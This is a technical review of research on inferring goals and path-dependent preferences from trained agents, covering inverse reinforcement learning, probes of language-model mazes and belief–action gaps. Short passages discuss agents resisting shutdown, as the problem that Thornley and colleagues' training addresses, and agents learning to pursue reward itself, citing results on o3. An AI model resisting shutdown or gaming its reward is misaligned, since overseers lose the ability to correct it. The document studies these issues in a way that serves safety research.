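The limited evidence suggests an outdated plan, since Taufeeque and colleagues' agent usually abandoned an inferior route once the researchers stopped imposing it. An agent that valued the route for its own sake would have kept taking it.

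## Fitting utility functions to trained agents

Experiments can partly settle whether a trained agent has a fixed utility function. You choose a candidate function, work out how an agent pursuing it would behave, and compare that with what the trained agent does. A match means little on its own, because Shah's construction can produce a utility function to fit any behaviour, and an agent that acts at random will sometimes do what a candidate function predicts.

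### Comparing a utility function with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a utility function by how much better it predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right, then goes left or right. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Real agents make mistakes, so the first step is to turn the utility function into predictions for every level of skill. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. With a single decision, this policy picks action a in situation s with probability

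P(a given s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′, s))

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of a in s, and the sum covers all the available actions. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the agent best:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P(action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

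Here the sum covers the agent's decisions, and the average is over the agent's actual behaviour. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts exactly that, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because β can be negative. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels it out.

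The same calculation applies to the junction of the T-maze. Suppose the agent always turns the correct way and the two cues are equally likely. A model that uses only the present observation must make the same prediction after both cues. The agent goes north half the time, so the best prediction gives north a probability of ½, and the score is 0 whatever utility function you try. A model that includes the remembered cue predicts every turn and scores ln 2.

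The measure can also distinguish memory from path-dependent preferences. For example, in the maze with the red and blue blocks, an agent might always go to red after one cue and to blue after the other, even though the cue carries no information about either block.

| What the model includes | T-maze | Red and blue blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Present observation, fixed utility for each outcome | 0 | 0 |
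| Observation and cue, fixed utility for each outcome | 0.69 | 0 |
| Observation and cue, utilities that vary with the cue | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Giving the model the agent's memory is enough in the T-maze, but with the blocks, the utilities themselves have to depend on the cue. MacDermott and colleagues' definition allows this, and they recommend something similar for agents whose goals depend on their instructions. These scores can't rule out an indifferent agent that uses the cue to break ties, so the test with longer walks is still needed.

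The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function can use. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's point again. MacDermott and colleagues hope to try utility functions that take a network's internal activations as input. For a recurrent agent, this could test directly whether its preferences depend on the past. The test would need a safeguard because a recurrent state can already contain the agent's next move, as the DRC's does. A utility function that favoured carrying out the stored move would then fit perfectly without explaining the agent's behaviour.

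A high score also doesn't show that the candidate is the agent's only possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, using a larger goal area each time. The score for the true reward fell as the task got easier, because more policies would have done well by luck. When they searched over many utility functions instead, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it fitted a narrower goal than the one the reward specified.

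### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the three usual ones:

- the agent always acts optimally;
- the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it picks better actions more often, by the same exponential rule as above but with long-run value in place of utility;
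- the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

All three normally come with a further assumption, that the agent's action probabilities depend only on the present state.

Memory makes this assumption false. In the T-maze, one turn earns 4 and the other −0.1, but to an observer who treats the present observation as the state, the agent appears to turn north half the time for no reason. A Boltzmann-rational agent would do this only if both turns were equally valuable, so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent doesn't care which way it goes.

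The observer can fix this by including the goal's location in the state, but only if the agent's memory is perfect. Suppose the agent turns the right way 80% of the time because it sometimes forgets the cue. The inferred difference in value between the two turns is then

ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ β ≈ 1.4 ÷ β

For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the inferred utility difference is about 4.6 ÷ β. If the observer uses the same β for both agents, the second seems to value the goal more than three times as much as the first, when it may only have a better memory.

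The problem also arises when the environment is fully observed. When the Sokoban agent paces, it makes different moves from the same board at different times. An observer who looks only at the board could infer from this that walking in a circle is about as valuable to the agent as making progress.

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the usual assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The assumption of optimality tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality is a safer assumption, because the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. These results concern policies that depend only on the present state, so they don't directly cover agents with memory. But an agent that paces could easily break the Boltzmann condition by favouring a wasteful move on some boards.

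You could make the assumption true again by counting the agent's memory as part of the state, but then you need to know how that memory changes from step to step, and for a trained network you usually don't. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a tiny mistake about how states change rules out any guarantee that the error in the inferred reward function will be below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference between two reward functions. A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause very large errors.

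The discount factor affects how much more an agent must value a reward to walk further for it. Suppose an agent walks three extra steps to reach red instead of blue. Red must be worth at least 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.4 times as much as blue if the discount factor is 0.9, and at least 8 times as much if it is 0.5.

Skalse and Abate's results are about the worst case, so a particular inference may still turn out well. Knowing that the true reward has some simple form can also help. But without a good model of the agent's memory, a reward function that fits its past behaviour may predict its future behaviour poorly.

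### Predicting preferences from training

Another approach is to test a utility model on choices that the agent never met in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object, such as a red cross, had a colour and a shape. Some agents trained with one goal object, and others with a second after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Some of the 276 pairs included colours and shapes that no agent had had as a goal.

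To summarise each agent's choices, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

These scores amount to a utility function over objects. Brown and Young fitted them on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would pick more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Training didn't require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so this accuracy is good evidence that a simple utility function can describe a trained agent outside its training.

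They also predicted the preferences from the training sequence alone. Their method gives each colour and each shape a value and adds them to get an object's value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total is high enough.

A simplified version shows how the first stage can affect the final preferences. Suppose all features start at 0 and change equally fast, and training stops when the goal object's feature values add up to 1. Training on red crosses gives red 0.5 and cross 0.5. If the agent then trains on black crosses, the shape already supplies half the required value, so cross rises to 0.75 and black only to 0.25. The agent values red more than black, even though it trained on black most recently. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would value black more.

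Brown and Young found all of these effects in the real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, shared features grew stronger, and an established feature held back new ones. Their full method also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and crosses were the easiest and black the hardest. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

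Brown and Young conclude that the values of such agents are "path dependent", where the path is the sequence of training stages. The effects of training are stored in the weights, which are the same in every test maze. The network processes one image at a time and has no recurrent state, so it can't remember anything from earlier in an episode. Two agents with different training can rank the same objects differently, but each agent keeps its ranking from one episode to the next.

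The same caution applies to the comparison with a "memoryless" version of the method, which used only the last training stage and did worse than the full version. This result shows that earlier training matters, but it isn't evidence of memory within an episode. A version that used both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full one, so the order had a real but fairly small effect.

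### Whether reward becomes the goal

These results fit Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. All of Brown and Young's agents got the same rewards, 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step, but they came to prefer different objects. Some kept pursuing features that their latest training had not rewarded. On Turner's account, if training strengthened computations that respond to crosses, the agent will keep responding to crosses even when they no longer bring reward.

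The argument also applies to agents that understand their own training. Suppose an agent works out that pressing a certain button would deliver reward. If it has never pressed the button, training has never strengthened pressing it, so the agent would press it only if its existing motives favoured doing so.

The best reply is that training favours the computations that earn the most reward, and if the tasks are varied enough, no simple substitute goal will earn as much as pursuing reward. "Go to the cross" works perfectly when the target is always a cross, but if the target kept changing and the agent could find out what its grader rewarded, an agent that pursued reward would do better. Højmark and colleagues' results on o3 support this.

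Since Turner allows for such agents, the disagreement is mostly about how often training will produce them. Brown and Young's agents don't help answer this question, because they can't work out during an episode what is being rewarded. They never observe their reward and can't remember earlier steps. An agent that pursued reward across changing tasks would usually need internal state to track what currently earns reward.

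### Trying to change a Craftax agent's goals

If an agent keeps its current goal in its internal state, changing that state might change what it pursues. A researcher tried this in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a buffer of past observations.

Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. But probes on the raw observations did just as well, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible step obvious. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

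Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent a little further, each with a single reward, such as killing cows or making torches, and then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. Transferring the weights for two tasks usually made the agent pursue both.

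The researcher thinks the agent has separate reflexes for particular goals and no general planner that could be redirected to a new goal. The failed attempt doesn't prove that the agent has no stored goal, since the network could represent one in a form that linear probes miss. But the experiment provides no evidence that this agent's goals depend on its history within an episode. They seem to depend mostly on its weights and current observations.

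### Agents trained to have incomplete preferences

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to have gaps in their preferences. They want agents that don't resist shutdown, so they propose giving an agent preferences about what it does in a given amount of time but none about how long it runs.

In the main example, the agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. A round normally lasts four steps, but the agent can press a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. An agent rewarded only for coins learns to press the button almost every time.

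Thornley and colleagues instead group the rounds into series of 64 and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In round i, a coin of value c earns

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c ÷ m

where N is how often the agent has chosen this length earlier in the series, k is the number of possible lengths and m is the most coin value it could collect in a round of this length. In the second round, repeating the first length multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05.

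It matters whether the agent can remember earlier rounds. The table shows the average multiplier over a series for several ways of choosing between two lengths.

| How the agent chooses | Average multiplier | Needs memory of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The same length every time | 0.29 | No |
| A fair coin toss each time | 1.04 | No |
| Strict alternation | 1.03 | Yes |
| One length for 32 rounds, then the other | 1.59 | Yes |

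An agent that could count rounds would therefore do best by following a fixed schedule, and would have no reason to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues' agents could not count rounds, because they observed only their position, which coins were left and whether the button was still there, and they carried nothing over from earlier rounds. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can.

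Memory would also have made the results harder to interpret. An agent that alternated would choose each length half the time, so its totals would suggest no preference, even though the previous round determined every choice. Thornley and colleagues define a lack of preference as choosing at random. By that definition, the alternating agent would prefer a short round one time and a long round the next, so it would have path-dependent preferences rather than a lack of preference.

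They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if the agent chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Their agents averaged 0.99, and the agents trained on coins alone averaged 0.20. Of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, their agents collected 90% and the coin-only agents 94%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a follow-up in which Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents with the same kind of reward. Those agents also came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

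 According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues see the method as a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

Random choice alone doesn't show that an agent's preferences are incomplete, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. Thornley and colleagues therefore use the sweetening test. In one grid, agents reliably took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 when both required a long round, but chose at random between the long round with the better coin and a short round with a coin worth 1. In another grid, agents chose at random between a long and a short round that each offered a coin worth 1. If a single agent did all of this, it couldn't be indifferent between the long and short rounds with equal coins, because it would then have preferred the long round with the better coin to the short round.

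But these were separate agents, each trained in one grid. Each could have been indifferent between the options it faced, so the experiment doesn't yet show a gap in any one agent's preferences. A single agent that made all these choices would be much better evidence, and Thornley and colleagues plan to train one.

Even so, the experiment shows that choosing randomly between lengths doesn't require internal state. The agents don't need it within a round either, because the button disappears once pressed, so an agent can tell from its current observation that it has time to reach the better coin.

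### An objection to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it.

One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so you can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. This is a problem with the test. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 here, which they interpret as a lack of evidence for the goal. You can get better evidence by adding some cheese.

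Their point about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or something yellow. Experiments can distinguish some descriptions, as moving the coin did for "get the coin" and "move right", but there will always be others that no experiment has yet distinguished. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem when several reward functions explain the same behaviour.

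Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that their weights have no pattern in common, though they accept that their choice of classifier might also explain the failure. A method that fails across many networks may still work within one. In the maze-solving network, for example, changing the channels that track the cheese made the mouse go to a different place.

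The observer chooses which variables and utility functions to test. But once those are fixed, the agent's behavior determines whether a function predicts its choices in new situations, and whether adding its history improves the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. These measures are enough to study path-dependent preferences by comparing a model with fixed utilities against one whose utilities vary with the past, even if neither model describes the agent's one true goal.

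## Beliefs, values and actions in language-model agents

To infer what an agent values from what it does, you need to know what it believes. This is easier in some ways with a language model, because you can read the reasoning it writes before it moves or ask it about the game. Three 2026 studies compared language models' beliefs or values with their actions. All three prompted existing models without training them on the tasks.

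### A past made of text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose each token it processes all the text so far, and the new token then becomes part of that text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M is the model and ⊕ means "followed by". They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time.

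In practice, models also store the activations they have computed for earlier text to avoid recomputing them. Levy and colleagues point out that this store contains nothing the model couldn't recompute from the text. A recurrent game agent has usually discarded its earlier observations, so it can't recover information that its recurrent state has lost.

For a language-model agent, "internal state" means the text it carries forward from earlier steps and the activations stored for that text. This definition treats the text as part of the agent. If two games leave the agent with the same text, the model assigns the same probabilities to what comes next.

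The program that writes the prompt determines how much information carries over from one move to the next. Some programs include a full record of the game, some a summary and some only the current position. If the prompt includes only the current position, the model's policy is memoryless across moves, however long it reasons before each one.

You can read an agent's memory without understanding it. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes every number with ten added, and subtracts the ten whenever it reads one back. The program gets the right answer, but its notes would mislead anyone who didn't know about the added ten. A model's written reasoning can also leave out most of the computation behind it.

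Text is usually the only carrier of state, but there are exceptions. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a language model that compresses its reasoning into a fixed-size block of numbers, adds the block to its next piece of input, and leaves the reasoning out of the text. The block is closer to a recurrent state than text is.

A model can also make poor use of a full record of its past. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model on mazes where most squares start out hidden, with a full record of the game in the prompt. The model still retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, did better only in avoiding walls. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next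 step. The researchers switched to fully visible mazes, though newer models may well do better on the partly hidden ones.

### Three explanations for a bad move

Suppose a model is at a junction, with the goal to the north and a useless key to the south, and it goes south. It may have a false belief, it may value the key, or its move may not follow from its beliefs and values.

Suppose the goal is in either the north or the south, and reaching it is worth 10 to the model. A probe gives the probability the model assigns to the goal being in the north, and the model's choices in other mazes show how much it values the key.

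| Explanation | Belief that the goal is north | Value of key | Expected value of north | Expected value of south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 10% | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Unusual values | 90% | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first two agents do maximise expected utility, given what they believe and want. Only the third is a problem for the utility model. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measure this problem with the belief–action gap:

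gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

It is 0 in the first two rows and 8 in the third. They also calculate how much the agent would gain from learning the true state before choosing. In the first row, an agent that knew where the goal was could always get 10 instead of an expected 9, so the information is worth 1.

A faulty probe can show a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the model has the wrong belief in the first row, but the probe reads 90% instead of 10%. The measured gap is then 8, and the model seems to act against a correct belief. This could easily happen, because researchers train such probes to predict where the goal really is. If the prompt shows the goal, the activations may still encode its true position even when the model has misread the maze in choosing its move.

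A blurry probe can instead hide a gap. If it reads 60% for the agent in the third row, north is worth 6 and south 4, so the measured gap shrinks from 8 to 2 even though the agent hasn't changed.

### The map and plan of a maze-solving model

Arghal and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI trained it on text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, to reason before answering. The researchers gave it grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from no inner walls to a dense maze. Each prompt showed the current grid but no earlier moves, so the model had to work out any plan again at each step.

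A small neural network, used as a probe, identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the activations just before the model began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, the network identified 76% of squares, while a linear probe identified only 39%. The decoded maps usually marked several squares around the true positions of the agent and the goal, and they showed walls poorly.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 58% on average were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze, which would make them cases of wrong belief.

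I don't think the numbers support this very strongly. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right in the true maze and only 82.5% were right on the decoded map. If the map captured what the model believed, and the model acted on its beliefs, the map should have fitted the moves better than the true maze did. Even the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were mostly right in the true maze (61–87%, depending on maze size).

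The researchers suspect that the probe causes part of the mismatch, because they had to pick one most likely square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true maze. But each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as right, so this score would tend to rise even if the candidates were unrelated to the model's beliefs.

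They also used a probe to decode the model's upcoming moves from its activations. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which guessing would almost never do. So the activations contain some information about the route ahead, but not much beyond the first few steps.

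To test whether the decoded information affected the model's choice, the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the agent or goal had moved. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying them at all layers changed it, but that is nearly the same as giving the model a different maze.

The same study has a possible case of unusual values. Some mazes had a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves went towards the key. Perhaps the model attaches some value to keys, which are worth collecting in most games. But the prompt also explained how keys open doors, so the model may have treated the key as something it might need. To tell these explanations apart, you could check whether the model still goes for the key after correctly answering that there is no door.

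### From decoded beliefs to actions

Okcu and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b again, in a 9 × 9 maze where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. The prompt gave the grid and whether the agent had the key, but no earlier positions or moves. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when they forced it to answer immediately.

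Probes for the agent's position, the key and the door supplied the beliefs. For the values, they used a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which gives each state a number so that the model tends to move to states with higher numbers. They found:

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

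They think reasoning brings the model's actions into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. That may be right, but the probe also became much less precise, identifying the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. As in the junction example, a less precise probe can shrink the gap on its own.

The estimated values are another weak point. They predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it on states held out from the fitting, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates. Each condition also had its own set of estimated values, which makes the two gaps harder to compare.

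In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly answering that the way was blocked. This evidence doesn't rely on a probe or on estimated values. But there are only three cases, and the researchers asked about the wall in a separate prompt. The question may have made the model compute something it hadn't computed when it moved.

The clearest results come from changing the text. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the model's reasoning from another, where it had made a different move. On average, the model then gave the other decision's move a probability of 60–67%, and its own original move only 13–17%. Adding a single sentence that called the second most likely move correct often changed the model's choice. The choice changed every time when the model had given its original move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when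 it had given that move at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. This result is expected if the text carries the state, because the model can still use the rest of the text. However, the experiments covered only some of the possible edits.

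The text experiments show that the model can make different moves in the same maze depending on what it has already written, so it isn't memoryless within a single decision. Its preferences may not have changed, because borrowed reasoning can change the model's beliefs by describing the agent as being somewhere else.

### Good moves that the model does not choose

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models represent how good each available action is. They tested gpt-oss-20b and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on two tasks. The first was a 5 × 5 maze where the agent saw only the neighbouring squares. A separate program added a map of everything seen so far to each prompt, so the model didn't have to remember the maze. The second was WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the prompt listed the model's earlier actions.

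In the maze, the researchers rated each move by how many steps would then remain to the goal, using the map known so far and treating unknown squares as open. A linear probe learned to predict these ratings from activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, they rated each product by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the final reward. The probe then had to pick the better of two products.

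| Model and task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, maze | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, maze | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maze | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| All three, WebShop | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

The maze results look very one-sided because the probe was right about 98% of the time or more, and a probe that accurate will beat any mediocre player. The margin therefore doesn't show whether the model worked out the ratings or the probe did. But the probe was linear, which limits how much it could work out itself, and it also did well where the agent had to go around an obstacle, so it wasn't just measuring the straight-line distance to the goal. This is decent evidence that the activations contain a ranking of the moves.

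The probe result is weaker evidence that the ranking represents the model's own values, because the researchers chose what the probe should predict. The chess network Leela is a better case of an agent acting against its own evaluation, because its developers trained one of its outputs to estimate its chance of winning.

Luo and colleagues next tried to make the models follow the ranking. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. So they compared prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked, learned how the activations shift when the ratings change, and applied a shift that favoured the move with the highest probe rating. On 100 new mazes, success rates rose from 14% to 30% for the small Qwen model, from 59% to 68% for the large one, and from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b. Rewards in WebShop also rose for all three.

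This shows that changes associated with value can influence the models' choices. But the researchers picked the moves to favour using a probe they had trained on the right answers, so the better scores don't show that the models would have found those moves themselves.

Many of the failures in the maze were loops, with the agent going back and forth between two squares. This happened in 81% of the small Qwen model's games. A memoryless policy explains the loops more simply than a forgotten plan or a preference for moving around. When the agent returns to a square without having discovered anything, the prompt is the same as before, so a model that always takes its most likely move repeats its earlier choice and stays in the loop, as a memoryless Sokoban agent would. Listing recent moves in the prompt would at least give the model the information it needs to detect the loop.

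### Training a model to act on its beliefs

Researchers can read a model's written beliefs without a probe, and written beliefs show a similar gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Google's language model Gemma 2 27B choose among options with unknown payoffs. The model had to calculate a score for each option and then act on the scores. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on that reasoning, a mismatch sometimes called the knowing–doing gap.

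*STOCKTAKE* (2026) measures how much the gap hurts performance by comparing each model with a player that makes ideal inferences from the same observations, much as Nayebi's measure of regret does.

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* that reinforcement learning can narrow the gap. Unlike the maze studies, theirs trained models on games, using three models that handle both images and text. In one game, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely to hide it. A guess is right half the time, whereas lifting one more cup shows where the cylinder is, so guessing makes sense only if the penalty for one extra step exceeds half the reward.

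Before each action, the agent wrote down which answers it thought were still possible. The next prompt included this list and the record of actions and observations, but not the agent's earlier reasoning. Before training, the models guessed on 3–68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own list still had several answers. After training, this fell to 0.1–2.2%.

The reward depended on how each action compared with what an ideal player would do given the evidence, not on the written belief. Training made the models' actions fit their written beliefs better, but it did not consistently make those beliefs more accurate. A utility model that uses the written beliefs should therefore predict the actions of the trained models better than those of the untrained models. However, the written belief may not guide the action, since both could come from the same reading of the evidence.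 Editing the belief and observing the agent's next action would help to settle this.

### Beliefs about other players

In games with several players, an agent may also need beliefs about what the others remember and will do. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied how a transformer might store such beliefs in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They trained small transformers only to predict the next token in a record of two simple simulated agents reacting to each other. The transformers themselves took no actions and received no rewards.

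An ideal observer could keep one joint belief about both agents, or a separate belief about each. Suppose each agent has three possible memory states, and the observer also predicts which of three actions the second agent will take next. A joint belief covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations and takes 26 numbers, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. Separate beliefs take 2 numbers for the first agent and 8 for the second, or 10 in all. If the two beliefs start out independent and the observer sees every action, the separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief.

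The transformers represented the beliefs about each agent separately. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992) from different parts of the activations. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. Similar edits did not work for every pair of simulated agents tested.

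The transformer needn't store these beliefs in a separate memory, since it can compute them from its input. A model that plays a game might store its beliefs differently from one that only observes. Hidden actions make it harder to keep beliefs about different agents separate. In one experiment, an ideal observer needed 8 numbers to represent its beliefs when it saw both agents' actions, but about 22 when it saw only one agent's, because its beliefs about the two became linked. The transformers' activations also became more complex. In a game where opponents can hide their moves, researchers may therefore be unable to change a model's belief about one player without disturbing its beliefs about the others.
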